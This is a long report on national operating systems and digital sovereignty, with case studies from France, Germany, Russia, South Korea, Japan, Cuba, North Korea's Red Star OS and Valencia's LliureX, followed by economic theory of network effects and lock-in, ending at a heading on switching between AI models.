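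Boget also said that free software had saved €534 million since 2004 on workstations and the force's smartphones. That is roughly €24 million a year, or €300 for each of today's workstations. The figure is the agency's own estimate of what it would otherwise have spent, and Boget gave no breakdown. The French tax authority estimates that LibreOffice saves it about €10 million a year on 110,000 to 115,000 workstations, or about €90 each. The tax authority's estimate covers only office software, so the two estimates do not conflict.

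To explain why the Gendarmerie succeeded and Munich turned back, PwC pointed to the Gendarmerie's larger scale and its smaller changes to Ubuntu. Because the changes were slight, two developers could maintain the Gendarmerie's version for 80,000 workstations, while Munich had more than ten developers for a fifth as many. Moving office software first doesn't explain the different outcomes, since most of Munich's departments did that too.

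The Gendarmerie also had an unusual workforce and chain of command. Boget said the change was carried out with military rigour and was "perhaps a bit abrupt". Officers alternate between field and technical postings, so the force has engineers who know its work and have a reason to stay despite better pay elsewhere. Such an organisation can keep to a plan for twenty years more easily than a city council that faces elections. Boget has an interest in presenting the project well, but few Windows machines remain, which supports his account.

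Mathieu Weill, the interior ministry's digital director, told the same inquiry that the rest of the ministry mostly still uses Windows, though usually with free office programs (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2026). So the Gendarmerie's method did not spread even to the other departments under the same minister.

The tax authority shows how long the intermediate stage can last. It has given preference to free software since 2010 and does not use Microsoft Office as standard, but its workstations run Windows. Its IT chief, Tomasz Blanc, testified that the authority could not have switched to Linux ten years ago because some of its tools needed Windows. It has since modernised or replaced those tools and is now studying a switch. Blanc is less worried about installing Linux than about being able to send security fixes and new programs remotely to more than 110,000 machines, which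 his staff already do very efficiently with Windows. He estimates that changing a whole IT system like this takes about a decade.

Both men said they apply the same approach to AI. The tax authority runs open language models on its own chips, which lets it keep its data and switch models. The Gendarmerie and police have an internal system that sends nothing to outside companies. The men discussed data, performance and the freedom to change supplier, but not whether a model's answers reflected French values. Boget also acknowledged that his agency, which had used free software to leave Microsoft, still relied on foreign suppliers for routers and processors.

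### Schleswig-Holstein and the French ministries

In 2024 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein announced a "digitally sovereign" workplace for its administration, a plan it had first set out in a report four years earlier. It wants to replace Windows and Microsoft's office programs, email and cloud services. It gives sovereignty, control of data, high licence costs and the local economy as its reasons.

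Schleswig-Holstein says it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source software in October 2025. That December it reported that almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration used LibreOffice. Many of the rest relied on specialist applications that needed Microsoft Office. But most of the state's desktops still ran Windows then, and Linux was at the trial stage. The state has therefore got about as far as Munich had around 2008, with office software well ahead of the operating system, although it has gone further with email, which Munich eventually moved to Microsoft Exchange.

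France made a broader commitment in April 2026. *Souveraineté numérique : l'État accélère la réduction de ses dépendances extra-européennes* (2026), the official announcement from the government's central digital directorate, DINUM, required each ministry to write a plan by autumn for reducing its dependence on suppliers outside Europe. The plans must cover workstations, antivirus software, databases, network equipment and AI. Only DINUM, with about 250 workstations, said that it would replace Windows with Linux. Headlines exaggerated the commitment. The Next Web wrote that all ministries had to leave Windows for Linux, but a ministry could comply and keep Windows for years.

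In October 2026 the Court of Auditors urged ministries to move away from Microsoft faster. It estimated that the state spent about €100 million on office and collaboration tools in 2025, according to Le Monde Informatique's *La Cour des comptes veut accélérer la sortie de Microsoft* (2026). Nearly 80% went to Microsoft, and the bill had risen by half in five years. The court wants ministries to start adopting free office software in 2027 and to finish in three or four years. It expects savings of €30 million to €65 million a year, before the cost of migrating, retraining staff and adapting the tools that rely on Microsoft's features.

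The court also rejected a popular compromise, in which a French company hosts Microsoft's products in a secure French data centre. That may protect the data better, but the supplier is still an American company subject to American law.

The court's recommendations are not binding and concern office programs rather than the operating system. Under French law, public bodies have had to "encourage" free software since 2016. Fermigier, who campaigns for a stronger rule, writes that no state body has moved its workstations to a free system on a large scale since the Gendarmerie finished its own move. In July 2026, the parliamentary inquiry proposed replacing encouragement with an obligation.

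Habit may be as large an obstacle as technology. Nearly all of the education ministry's applications run in a browser, so its 40,000 administrative staff could in principle change operating system without much trouble, but most still use Windows and Office. The inquiry sent its questions to Audran Le Baron, the ministry's digital director, in Excel format. He told the inquiry that people in government are used to emailing each other Word and Excel files, and that no ministry can end this alone.

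Linux does not guarantee sovereignty. France's family-benefit offices are moving 2,400 public terminals to a Linux system from the company IGEL, but the product is not free software. *Les CAF de France passent à Linux, mais pas au logiciel libre* (Boero, 2026) questions whether the system provides the sovereignty that the benefits agency claims for it.

### Russia's Astra Linux

Russia has used much stronger compulsion. Its best-known national operating system is Astra Linux, which the Russian company RusBITech built on Debian. *Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* (Epifanova and Dietrich, 2022) reports that many ministries and the military used it for sensitive work in early 2022. The public mostly used other systems. In January 2022, Windows had 53.6% of the Russian market across computers and phones, and Linux had 1%. Among computers alone, Linux ran on about one in 60. These figures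 come from website visits, so they miss government machines that never connect to the public internet.

Epifanova and Dietrich argued that Russians would switch operating systems only if the state banned the old ones or domestic systems became better than foreign ones. They thought a ban would be politically and economically difficult and saw no sign of a better system. Officials and businesses were reluctant to give up the Western programs they knew. Russian replacements also worked poorly with foreign products and with each other. For example, a domestic database might not work with a domestic operating system.

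The Russian government had been trying to change this through its purchasing rules. Since 2016, state bodies have had to choose from an official register of Russian software unless nothing on it meets their needs. That exception allowed many of them to keep buying Windows.

Within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft and many other Western suppliers suspended new sales in Russia. The Russian government also tightened its rules. In March, President Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software by 1 January 2025 in the important systems of critical infrastructure, such as energy, transport and banking.

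The government had earlier considered a 2021 deadline, in a draft from 2020. Foreign software was still in wide use when the 2025 deadline passed, and the digital ministry then prepared rules that would give many operators until 2028 and some of them until 2030. The repeated delays suggest that the state could forbid foreign software faster than Russian companies could replace it. Power stations and railways also have specialist applications like those that troubled Munich, and a failed migration there can do more harm.

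Astra Linux has nevertheless benefited. State customers had to buy a Russian system, their usual supplier had stopped selling, and Astra already had the security certificates many of them needed. Its parent company listed in Moscow in 2023. The sales show that the mandate and sanctions created a market, but not that users prefer the product. As with Huawei, losing access to American technology created demand for a domestic system that years of official encouragement had not, although Astra's main customers are the state and its suppliers rather than the public.

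Russia still depended on foreign technology in other ways. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured its two main computer processors, Baikal and Elbrus. In late 2021, TSMC supplied about 5,000 Baikal chips a month, a tiny number for a country of more than 140 million people. Sherman (2024), writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded that Russian companies had done better at replacing software than hardware. He also found that Russia depended more on Chinese technology than it had before the invasion of Ukraine. Russian software also has foreign roots. Astra's developers build on Debian and the Linux kernel, whose leaders removed several Russian maintainers in 2024.

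### South Korea's encryption standard

South Korea shows how a sovereignty measure can increase dependence on a foreign product. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data such as passwords and payments on their way to a bank. Web browsers for foreign customers generally used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1997 a student in California used a network of ordinary computers to break such a key in three and a half hours.

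South Korea wanted safer online banking and didn't want to wait for permission from the US government, so its information security agency began developing SEED, an encryption standard with 128-bit keys, in 1998. It was technically sound, and its specification was public. But foreign browsers did not include it, so banks had to give each customer an extra program.

They came to deliver that program mostly through ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that lets a web page install and run Windows software from inside the Internet Explorer browser. The government also set up a system of digital certificates, files that prove a person's identity, and financial rules made them compulsory for online banking and many purchases. Customers kept the certificates on their computers in a form that standard browsers could not use, so signing a payment required the ActiveX program, and therefore Internet Explorer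 and Windows.

The United States relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and foreign browsers soon offered strong encryption as standard. This largely removed the original reason for the Korean programs, but banks had already built their services around them, and Korean rules still required the certificates. Internet Explorer accounted for well over 90% of South Korean browsing in the late 2000s. People with a Mac or a Linux PC often could not bank or shop online. A company trying to sell a Korean operating system would have had the same problem.

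Because of this dependence, Microsoft's product decisions had unusually large effects. When Windows Vista restricted ActiveX in 2007, many banking and government sites stopped working properly, and officials advised people to delay upgrading. The system also unintentionally weakened security, because people got used to agreeing whenever a website asked to install something.

In 2014, after complaints that foreigners could not buy Korean goods online, South Korean regulators dropped the certificate requirement for card purchases. The certificates lost their special legal status in December 2020, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. South Korea had always controlled the encryption, but it had less control over the browser and operating system that people needed in order to use it, and its own rules had made both harder to replace.

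### Japan's TRON and Cuba's Nova

Japan's attempt predates Linux. Ken Sakamura of the University of Tokyo started TRON in 1984 as a family of operating systems, including one for personal computers that Japanese authorities planned to put in schools. NEC, which dominated the Japanese PC market with machines running Microsoft's MS-DOS, was reluctant to support it, and this weakened the project. In 1989 the United States listed TRON as a possible trade barrier. It never imposed sanctions, but manufacturers lost interest and the plan for schools collapsed. TRON failed as a rival to Windows, but its branch for embedded computers, the small ones inside products such as cameras and cars, spread widely and is still in use. Users of those products never had to choose an operating system or look for applications.

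Cuba presented Nova, its national operating system, in 2009. The American embargo prevented Cuba from buying Microsoft's products normally, and officials also worried that American agencies might have hidden access to them. Developers at the University of Information Sciences in Havana built the first version on Gentoo, a Linux distribution, and later versions on Ubuntu. A project leader hoped that more than half of Cuba's computers would run Linux within five years. Reliable figures on adoption are hard to find, but pirated Windows, which had also competed with Red Flag in China, remained common.

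### Comparison of the cases

| Case | Trigger | Mandate | Order of migration | Outcome | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munich, LiMux | End of support for Windows NT 4.0 | City council decision | Mostly office software, then operating system | Reached its target in 2012; council reversed it in 2017 | Share of workplaces on LiMux, with a goal of 80% |
| French Gendarmerie, GendBuntu | Licence costs; replacement of Windows XP | Orders from the force's leadership | Office software, then operating system | Still in use; Windows on about 1% to 3% of workstations | Workstations moved; estimated spending avoided |
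| Schleswig-Holstein | Sovereignty, data control and licence costs | State government decision | Email and office software, then operating system | Email finished and office software well advanced by the end of 2025; Linux in trials | Mailboxes and workplaces moved |
| French ministries | Worries about non-European suppliers | Duty to write a plan, with no general order to leave Windows | Varies; free office programs often come first | Windows still dominant in 2026 | No common target for operating systems |
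| Russia, Astra Linux | Security fears, then war and sanctions | Purchasing rules and bans on use | Varies by organisation | Growing state use; deadlines missed and moved | Compliance with deadlines; sales |
| South Korea, SEED | American limits on exported encryption | Financial and certificate rules | Encryption only; browser and operating system unchanged | Strong encryption, but years of dependence on Internet Explorer | Secure transactions; nobody set a goal for independence from Microsoft |
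| Japan, TRON | Wish for a Japanese computer standard | Plan for schools, later dropped | New system from the start | Failed on PCs; widespread in embedded devices | Adoption by manufacturers |
| Cuba, Nova | American embargo and security fears | Government policy of moving to free software | Gradual, led by state institutions | Limited, with poor data | Hoped-for share of computers on Linux |

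## Inspection of the software for foreign parts and changed values

For most layers of a national operating system, the developers either copy existing code, which they can then alter, or take a supplier's product and change only its settings. The table shows what they usually do at each layer of a Linux-based system, starting with the hardware.

| Layer | Who controls it | What national projects usually do | What a foreign decision could still do |
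| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor | Mostly American and British designers, and factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan | Buy it; China and Russia also design some | Stop production or withdraw a design licence |
| Firmware, which starts the machine | Makers of chips and PCs | Configure it | Hold back security fixes or refuse to sign a startup program |
| Kernel | Linus Torvalds and the maintainers who work with him | Copy it and add patches | Reject a country's changes or drop support for its hardware |
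| Desktop | International projects such as KDE and GNOME | Copy and restyle it; a few write their own | Little, beyond ending cooperation |
| Browser engine, which draws web pages | Google, Mozilla and Apple | Copy it and change the settings | Change what websites can rely on |
| Office file formats | Microsoft for Word and Excel files; a standards body for OpenDocument | Adopt OpenDocument but keep opening Microsoft's files | Change Microsoft's programs so that their files display badly elsewhere |
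| Applications | Many separate companies | Replace the common ones and keep many specialist ones | Withdraw the Linux version or stop selling |
| Developer tools | Mostly American companies and projects | Use them as they are | Block accounts or a whole country's internet addresses |

Russia's Baikal processors were supposed to replace Intel's and AMD's in state-owned companies. Baikal Electronics designed them around technology from the foreign firms MIPS and Arm, and TSMC manufactured them. *Russian Baikal CPUs Are Losing Their Place in the Linux Kernel* (Rudra, 2026) reports that after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the company lost its manufacturer and its Arm production licences, and 150,000 finished chips were stuck in Taiwan after a seizure. By the end of 2024 Baikal had shipped only 85,000 processors in total. A plant in Kaliningrad tried putting the silicon into its casing, the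 last step of production, but stopped in November 2025 because it had too little silicon, according to *Linux Kernel Stripped of Support for Russian Baikal Processors* (www1.ru, 2026). Baikal now also makes a small controller chip based on RISC-V, a design that anyone may use without a licence, but the company still needs a factory.

Firmware gets less attention, but on many PCs it checks a digital signature before starting an operating system. Microsoft signs the startup program that most Linux distributions use. A ministry can turn the check off or install its own keys, but it has to do so on every machine.

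National operating systems increasingly copy the same underlying software. *These Countries Have Linux-Based National Operating Systems* (Prakash, 2015, updated August 2026) lists systems from Venezuela, India, Argentina, Turkey and Russia that build on Debian. Turkey's Pardus, once known for its own package manager, the program that installs and updates software, is now among them. The developers of Nova and Kylin also moved to more widely used foundations. Staying close to a popular distribution lets a small team use other people's fixes, which helped the French Gendarmerie maintain its system with two developers. Projects that did not find a sustainable arrangement tend to become inactive. Indonesia's IGOS Nusantara, for example, last had a finished release in 2016.

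Moving applications into the browser, as Munich planned, makes it easier to change operating systems. But it also gives more influence to whoever develops the browser engine, as South Korea found with Internet Explorer. File formats are easier to free from one supplier, because OpenDocument is a published standard that any company can use. The British government adopted it in 2014 and Italy's defence ministry in 2015, according to Sarkar. But other offices keep sending Word and Excel files.

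Developers can suddenly lose access to their tools. In early 2022, some contributors to OpenBMC, open-source firmware for managing servers, lost access to the code-hosting site GitHub, which Microsoft owns. *Update on some maintainers / contributors* (Williams, 2025) says they were associated with one company. In August 2024, the developers of OpenTofu, a tool for setting up cloud computers, blocked Russian internet addresses from its repository and Russian developers from contributing, according to The New Stack's *Open Source Is Not Local Source, and the Case for Global Cooperation* (2025). Russians who already had a copy of the tool could keep using it.

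### The removal of Russian maintainers from Linux

On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the stable versions of the Linux kernel, removed about a dozen Russian developers from its MAINTAINERS file. The file lists who is responsible for each part of the kernel. Maintainers review changes proposed to their part and decide which go forward. Anyone may propose a change, and most kernel developers are not maintainers, as heise's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* points out. Kroah-Hartman cited only "various compliance requirements" and said the developers could return if they provided "sufficient documentation".

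Torvalds refused to reverse the decision. He blamed Russian trolls for much of the protest and told critics to read the news about sanctions. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, objected that his remarks about Russian aggression and his Finnish nationality did not explain the legal reasons.

Six days after the removal, another maintainer, James Bottomley, published a summary of the lawyers' advice. The US Treasury keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals, people and organisations that Americans generally may not do business with. Bottomley (2024) explained in *MAINTAINERS* that nobody could stay in the file if their employer was on that list or owned by a company on it. The documentation Kroah-Hartman wanted had to prove that a developer did not work for such an employer. In a separate message to Serge Semin, one of the developers removed, Bottomley (2024) apologised for how the project had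 handled the matter. He said the project could not ignore American law because all of the Linux infrastructure and many maintainers were in the United States. He hoped the Treasury would be satisfied and that "we won't also have to remove any existing patches".

Huawei's developers kept their positions. Since 2019 the company has been on a different list, a trade blacklist that does not trigger the same ban on dealings. Huawei can therefore influence Linux partly because of which American list it is on, and the US government could change the listing.

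Some free-software developers and lawyers thought the project had gone too far. The blog post *On Linux MAINTAINERS file removal of Russian developers* (2024) argues that the project lacked a proper legal analysis and judged people by a nationality it presumed from their names, email addresses and employers. *Linux banned Russian contributors* (Sanders, 2024), written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, calls the removal defensible but unnecessary. Sanders argues that no American sanction on Russia prevents Russians from contributing to American projects under the GPL, the licence Linux uses. One order does forbid Americans to provide software services to people in Russia, but a Russian who sends code to Linux is not receiving such a service.

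The Linux Foundation was more worried about what happens after the code arrives, because a maintainer who discusses a patch with its author and helps improve it might be providing a service to that author. Its *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) acknowledges that the Treasury had given no clear guidance on this. It also warns that people can break these sanctions without knowing it, which makes caution understandable even if Sanders is right about the law.

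### The right to use Linux and a voice in its development

Russian developers kept nearly all of their right to use Linux but lost much of their influence over what new versions contain. The GPL still lets Astra's developers download and change each new version. Under the Linux Foundation's guidance, a maintainer may accept and improve an unsolicited fix from a developer at a listed company, but should not discuss it with the developer. A driver that makes the company's own processor work with Linux would probably be a problem, even if the company paid someone in another country to submit it.

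Semin had written most of the code that let Linux run on Baikal processors. In his farewell letter, he said that even if he could still send patches, he had lost the motivation to do so as a volunteer. In early 2026 other developers started deleting the Baikal code. Shevchenko (2026), an Intel engineer, removed 359 lines for one component of the Baikal-T1, an older chip used mainly in network equipment, saying that nobody was going to finish supporting it.

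The removal of the maintainers was only one reason the kernel dropped Baikal code. Support for the Baikal-T1 had never been complete, and the chips were rare even in Russia. Kernel developers regularly delete code that has no maintainer or few users. Linux 7.1, which dropped more Baikal code, also began to drop support for Intel's i486, a processor from 1989. But the decision was not purely technical, because sanctions had stopped production of the Baikal chips and helped drive away the person most likely to keep their code in the kernel.

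Alexey Smirnov, chairman of Basalt SPO, the Russian company that makes the ALT distribution, played down the damage. He told www1.ru (*Linux Disables Support for "Baikal T-1" Chips*, 2026) that users could stay on an older kernel, or that developers could copy the deleted code into a newer one. Rudra says version 6.18 is the last suitable kernel. The international developers will maintain it until December 2028, according to OpenNET's *Прекращение поддержки LTS-ядер Linux 5.10 и 5.15* (2026) ("End of support for the Linux 5.10 and 5.15 LTS kernels"). After that, Russian developers will have to write security fixes for it themselves or adapt the Baikal code to later versions.

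ALT's developers already do this kind of work for the Baikal-M, a more powerful chip. In February 2026, Gnusarev (2026) posted one of 35 patches that add support for the chip to ALT's own kernel. He labelled his patch "Do-not-upstream", meaning that nobody should send it to the main Linux project. A few dozen patches are manageable, but the team has to check them against each new kernel and fix any that no longer apply.

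A full break would take far more work. According to The Record's *Russia says it might build its own Linux community*, Russia's digital ministry called the removal of the maintainers discrimination and said it would build an "alternative structure" with other countries. Linux 7.1 took about two months to develop and included 17,275 changes from 2,589 developers, according to *Linux 7.1* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site. About 41% of the changes concerned device drivers. A Russian version could keep copying changes from Linux, but then it would not be very independent. If it stopped, Russia and its partners would need many more kernel developers. Russia has fewer available than before the war, since around 100,000 technology specialists left in 2022, according to Sherman.

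This kind of dependence is less dangerous than dependence on a supplier who can switch a product off, and it may be acceptable for most countries. Most governments can run their offices without a kernel maintainer of their own, though a say in the kernel's development matters more to a country that makes its own processors.

### Values in what a system permits, records and defaults to

Most national operating systems were meant to change who supplied the software, and few of their makers tried to change its values. But software can carry values that are not stated in it. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued that technologies can be political in two ways. Some require a particular social arrangement, as an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. Others are designed in a way that settles a political question. Winner's best-known example was the low bridges over Long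 Island's parkways. He said that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on buses. Historians have since disputed whether Moses intended this, but the argument does not depend on this case, because a bridge too low for buses excludes bus passengers whatever its designer wanted.

North Korea's Red Star is the clearest example among national operating systems. Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess, who worked at the German security company ERNW, examined a leaked copy of version 3.0 and presented their findings in 2015. Their *Lifting the Fog on Red Star OS* describes a complete desktop system made to look like Apple's. Its developers at the state-run Korea Computer Centre started with Fedora, an American-sponsored Linux distribution, and the KDE desktop. They modified the Firefox browser to point its settings to North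 Korea's internal network, and adapted OpenOffice for local use.

Red Star's developers also added a program that marks files. The researchers first suspected this when they found a function with "Watermarking" in its name. To test it, they plugged a USB stick containing a Word document into a computer running Red Star. The document's checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, changed even though they had not opened the document. ERNW's *RedStar OS Watermarking* (2015) shows that the system had written 32 bytes into an empty part of the file.

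Grunow and Schiess found that the bytes the program adds to a file are the serial number of the computer's hard disk, encrypted with a key that is the same in every copy of Red Star. When somebody passes a photo to a friend who also uses Red Star, the friend's computer adds a second mark after the first. An official who finds the photo can decrypt the marks and, with a record of who owns which disk, trace how it passed from person to person.

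The researchers confirmed that the marking works for Word documents, JPEG and PNG images, and AVI videos. They found no marking of programs, which an antivirus system would be expected to track, and concluded that the aim was to trace the spread of information. The marking was unreliable when a user only plugged in a USB stick, but usually worked once the user opened the file.

Red Star also has what looks like a virus scanner. It compares files with a hidden list of patterns and immediately deletes any that match. The list seemed to contain Korean and Chinese phrases, some of them disturbing when the researchers put them through Google Translate. The researchers could not confirm what the list was meant to catch. The developers made these functions hard to remove. If a user alters certain protected files, the computer restarts, and it may keep restarting, which makes it unusable.

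Grunow and Schiess found the marking program in Red Star's code, and it worked when they tested it. But they had never been to North Korea and could not be certain that their copy was genuine, though it matched what an earlier speaker had shown from the country. They did not see the system reporting files or serial numbers to the authorities, and they found no obvious back doors, although they had not checked all the code. They also found a tool for encrypting private files, which they had not expected. It is unclear how many North Koreans used Red Star.

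The North Korean state wrote its values into shared code. The foreign developers of Fedora and KDE could not prevent this, because anyone is free to modify their software for any purpose. The Korea Computer Centre made ordinary office software useful for surveillance by adding a few programs, without having to rewrite the whole system.

The regional government of Valencia, in Spain, used the same freedom for a gentler purpose when it launched LliureX, a Linux distribution for schools, in May 2005. The name comes from *lliure*, the Valencian word for "free" (sven_nevs, 2005, *Espagne : La région de Valence possède également sa distribution GNU/Linux LliureX*). Valencian is the local name for Catalan, which Softpedia's *LliureX Desktop* lists as the system's main language, with others available. *Valencia Region Government Completes Switch to LibreOffice* reports that when the region finished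 moving its offices, courts and schools to LibreOffice in 2013, its technology department named software in Valencian as well as Spanish among the benefits, along with lower costs and independence from suppliers.

LliureX is still in use after more than twenty years. Interoperable Europe's *Lliurex initiative keeps going with Lliurex 23* (2024) reports more than 120,000 workstations by 2019, but also gives a figure of 110,000 computers in schools. The larger figure may come from the LibreOffice migration, which covered 120,000 PCs across the whole administration. Neither figure measures whether pupils now use more Valencian. LliureX does give the language modest support, because a child can work in Valencian without having to look for the setting.

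A later change to LliureX shows that local values can conflict with digital sovereignty. In July 2024 the education department changed the default search engine from Qwant, which is French, to DuckDuckGo, which is American, because of privacy concerns. Anyone who counted only European components would see this as a step backwards.

### Why a language model carries values differently

These examples show that an operating system carries values through what it permits, what it records and what it does by default. Red Star restricts and records, while LliureX mainly changes defaults. An operating system rarely contains an explicit opinion, although its makers have to put Crimea in a time zone and choose a name for Taiwan in a list of countries. But a user can type an essay for or against Taiwan's independence, and the operating system will save either one.

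A language model carries values in the same three ways as an operating system. Its developer decides which requests it refuses, the company that runs it may keep the conversations, and it has a usual language and tone. Unlike an operating system, it also writes essays and answers questions. If a user asks whether Taiwan should be independent, or whether grown children should take in their parents, the answer contains judgements or visibly avoids them. Even a summary of the arguments reflects a choice about which ones to include. A national model will therefore give some kind of answer to nearly all political and moral questions, most of which a national operating system could leave alone.

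For this reason, the history of national operating systems is stronger evidence about dependence than about values. Much like the developers of Astra or ALT, governments that adapt an open-weight model can keep the copy they have but have little control over the next version. The history is much weaker evidence about whether they can change a model's opinions, because most national operating systems were never meant to change anyone's opinions, and Red Star and LliureX relied on settings and separate programs that an engineer can identify.

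That difference also affects maintenance. Grunow and Schiess could list the programs to stop and the files to replace to disable Red Star's surveillance. ALT's developers can move their Baikal patches to a new kernel and see which no longer apply. A team that has trained a foreign base model to answer differently about Taiwan has no comparable patch to carry over, and usually has to repeat the training when its developer releases a new one.

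## Economic theory of lock-in, and how far it applies to AI models

Chinese customers who bought PCs with Red Flag Linux often replaced the operating system with pirated Windows. Economists explain such choices in several ways, some of which fit AI models better than others. A network effect makes a product more useful to each person as more people use it. A switching cost is the money, time and work it takes to change products. Increasing returns are advantages that grow with adoption, whether they come from network effects or better and cheaper production.

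### How a small lead can grow

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes different ways a buyer can benefit from other people's purchases. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A computer's owner benefits indirectly, because software companies write more programs for popular machines. Operating systems depend mostly on this indirect effect.

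In their model, a person will pay up to

$$r + v(y^e)$$

for a product, where $r$ is what the product itself is worth to that person, $y^e$ is the number of users the person expects it to have, and $v(y^e)$ is the value of having that many other users. People have to buy before they know what everyone else will do, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. If buyers expect one product to dominate, they will pay more for it, and it does. The same costs and tastes can therefore produce a market with one seller or with several.

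Compatibility removes this uncertainty. When all products work together, their users form a single network, and in the model the firms share the market equally. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small ones tend to favour it.

The court that tried Microsoft in Washington called the indirect effect the "applications barrier to entry". The Department of Justice's *The Applications Barrier to Entry* (2006) reproduces the court's finding that few customers would leave Windows even if Microsoft charged far more than a competitive price for a long time. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that disputed the ruling, the judge thought a rival would need something like the 70,000 programs available for Windows and could not afford to create them.

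*Coordination and Lock-In* explains that switching costs give a seller power over its existing customers, while network effects also give it power over people who have not bought yet. Companies therefore compete for early customers with low introductory prices and recover the money later. Bill Gates similarly planned to collect money later from Chinese users of pirated Windows.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the typewriter keyboard to show how a product can keep an early lead. At the start of the 1880s, only about 5,000 machines in the United States had the QWERTY layout, and rivals soon offered other layouts. But when touch typing appeared later that decade, its first users learned it on QWERTY. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most offices had. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY,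 although newer designs no longer had the typebar jams that the layout was meant to reduce.

David identified three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of a system must be compatible, as a keyboard's layout must match the one a typist has memorized. The system must become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it. And people must have made investments that are hard to reverse. Manufacturers adapted to typists because they could change a keyboard cheaply, while typists found it hard to learn a new layout.

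Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how chance could decide which technology wins. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a simple numerical version. People choose in turn between technologies A and B. Each person gets 10 units of benefit from their favourite or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. At first they all choose their favourite. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. For example, if A has 80 adopters and B has 55, a person who prefers B would get 16 units from A and 15.5 from B.

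If people choose between two technologies in random order and are equally likely to prefer either, one technology will eventually get far enough ahead to become locked in, but nobody can know in advance which.

The result can also be bad for everyone. Suppose A gives each person a benefit of 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while B gives 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 90 adoptions, A gives the next person 19, but B would have given 31 if the first 90 people had chosen it. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily reverse such an outcome.

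### The objection that better products win

In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) accept that history affects which products people use, but doubt that it often leaves them with bad ones. They distinguish harmless persistence, mistakes nobody could have foreseen, and mistakes people could have avoided at a reasonable cost. They count only the last as a market failure, and they found no proven example of it in private markets. In Arthur's example, a company that owned B could sell it below cost until enough people used it, then raise the price.

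They also questioned the story of QWERTY. David had cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis considered those experiments dubious and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. For a later book, they read 15 years of software reviews. According to the Independent Institute, which published the book, Microsoft won markets such as spreadsheets when its products were better and lost others, such as personal finance, when they were not.

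In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David replied that this reasoning was circular. Because no company had found it profitable to fix the problem, critics inferred that there was no problem. But a typist or an office may lose by changing alone even if everyone would gain by changing together. He also asked why his side had to prove that the losses were large when the critics had not proved that they were small. Puffert adds that buyers and owners often don't know which technology to back because they can't tell in time which will turn out better.

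The most useful evidence comes from *Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009), which studied 19 markets for personal computer products, mostly software, between 1982 and 1999, using magazine reviews to measure quality. The market leader changed often, usually soon after a different product became the best. Network effects existed but tended to help the better product, probably because people who copied their colleagues often copied someone who cared about quality.

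Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, pointed out that this sample includes only products that companies thought worth launching. Some companies may have given up on better products because they expected network effects to keep those products from succeeding. Operating systems probably have the strongest network effects of the markets in the study, and he suggested they might be an exception. Windows and its predecessor DOS had led for more than 25 years without being clearly better than the Macintosh or Linux.

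So quality seems to explain Excel's success well and Windows' long dominance less well. But an operating system's quality is hard to separate from network effects. A Chinese user who couldn't run QQ on NeoKylin had good reason to call NeoKylin a worse product, but it lacked QQ largely because it had so few users.

### A worked example

A simple formula can combine these ideas. Let a user's benefit from a system be

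$$U = q + ws - c,$$

where $q$ is the system's quality, $s$ is its share of users, $w$ is the strength of the network effect, and $c$ is the cost of switching to it. Someone who stays with their present system pays no $c$. The numbers below are invented, so only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose a foreign and a domestic system both have a quality of 10, and the domestic one has 10% of users. Let $w$ be 20 and $c$ be 3, which might suit an operating system. Staying with the foreign system gives $10 + 20 \times 0.9 = 28$. Switching gives $10 + 20 \times 0.1 - 3 = 9$. The domestic system therefore needs a quality advantage of 19 just to break even, which would make it almost three times as good. In general, the advantage it needs is

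$$w(1 - 2s) + c.$$

Governments can change different parts of this sum. The table starts from the same numbers and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Benefit of switching | Benefit of staying | Remaining shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 28 | 19 |
| A subsidy pays the whole switching cost | 12 | 28 | 16 |
| A sanction halves the foreign system's quality | 9 | 23 | 14 |
| A mandate raises the domestic share to 30% | 13 | 24 | 11 |
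| The domestic system runs all the foreign system's programs | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| A mandate raises the domestic share to 60% | 19 | 18 | None |

Red Flag's subsidies addressed the smallest part of its problem and could not supply the programs that home users lacked.

The French Gendarmerie's leadership ordered everyone to move to Linux. An officer who moved alone would have faced most of the shortfall. But for work that stays inside the force, the relevant share is the share among colleagues, and an order can raise that to nearly 100%. Moving to OpenOffice first had also reduced the switching cost. Munich's council could give a similar order to its staff but not to the suppliers of specialist applications. Those suppliers were deciding what to support for customers across Germany, so the relevant network for their programs was much larger than the city.

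American restrictions made Android less valuable to Huawei. Early HarmonyOS phones could still run Android apps, so their buyers had access to almost the whole Android network no matter how few people used HarmonyOS. The formula can't explain why Huawei had the engineers to build its own system, or why customers already liked its phones.

### Switching between AI models

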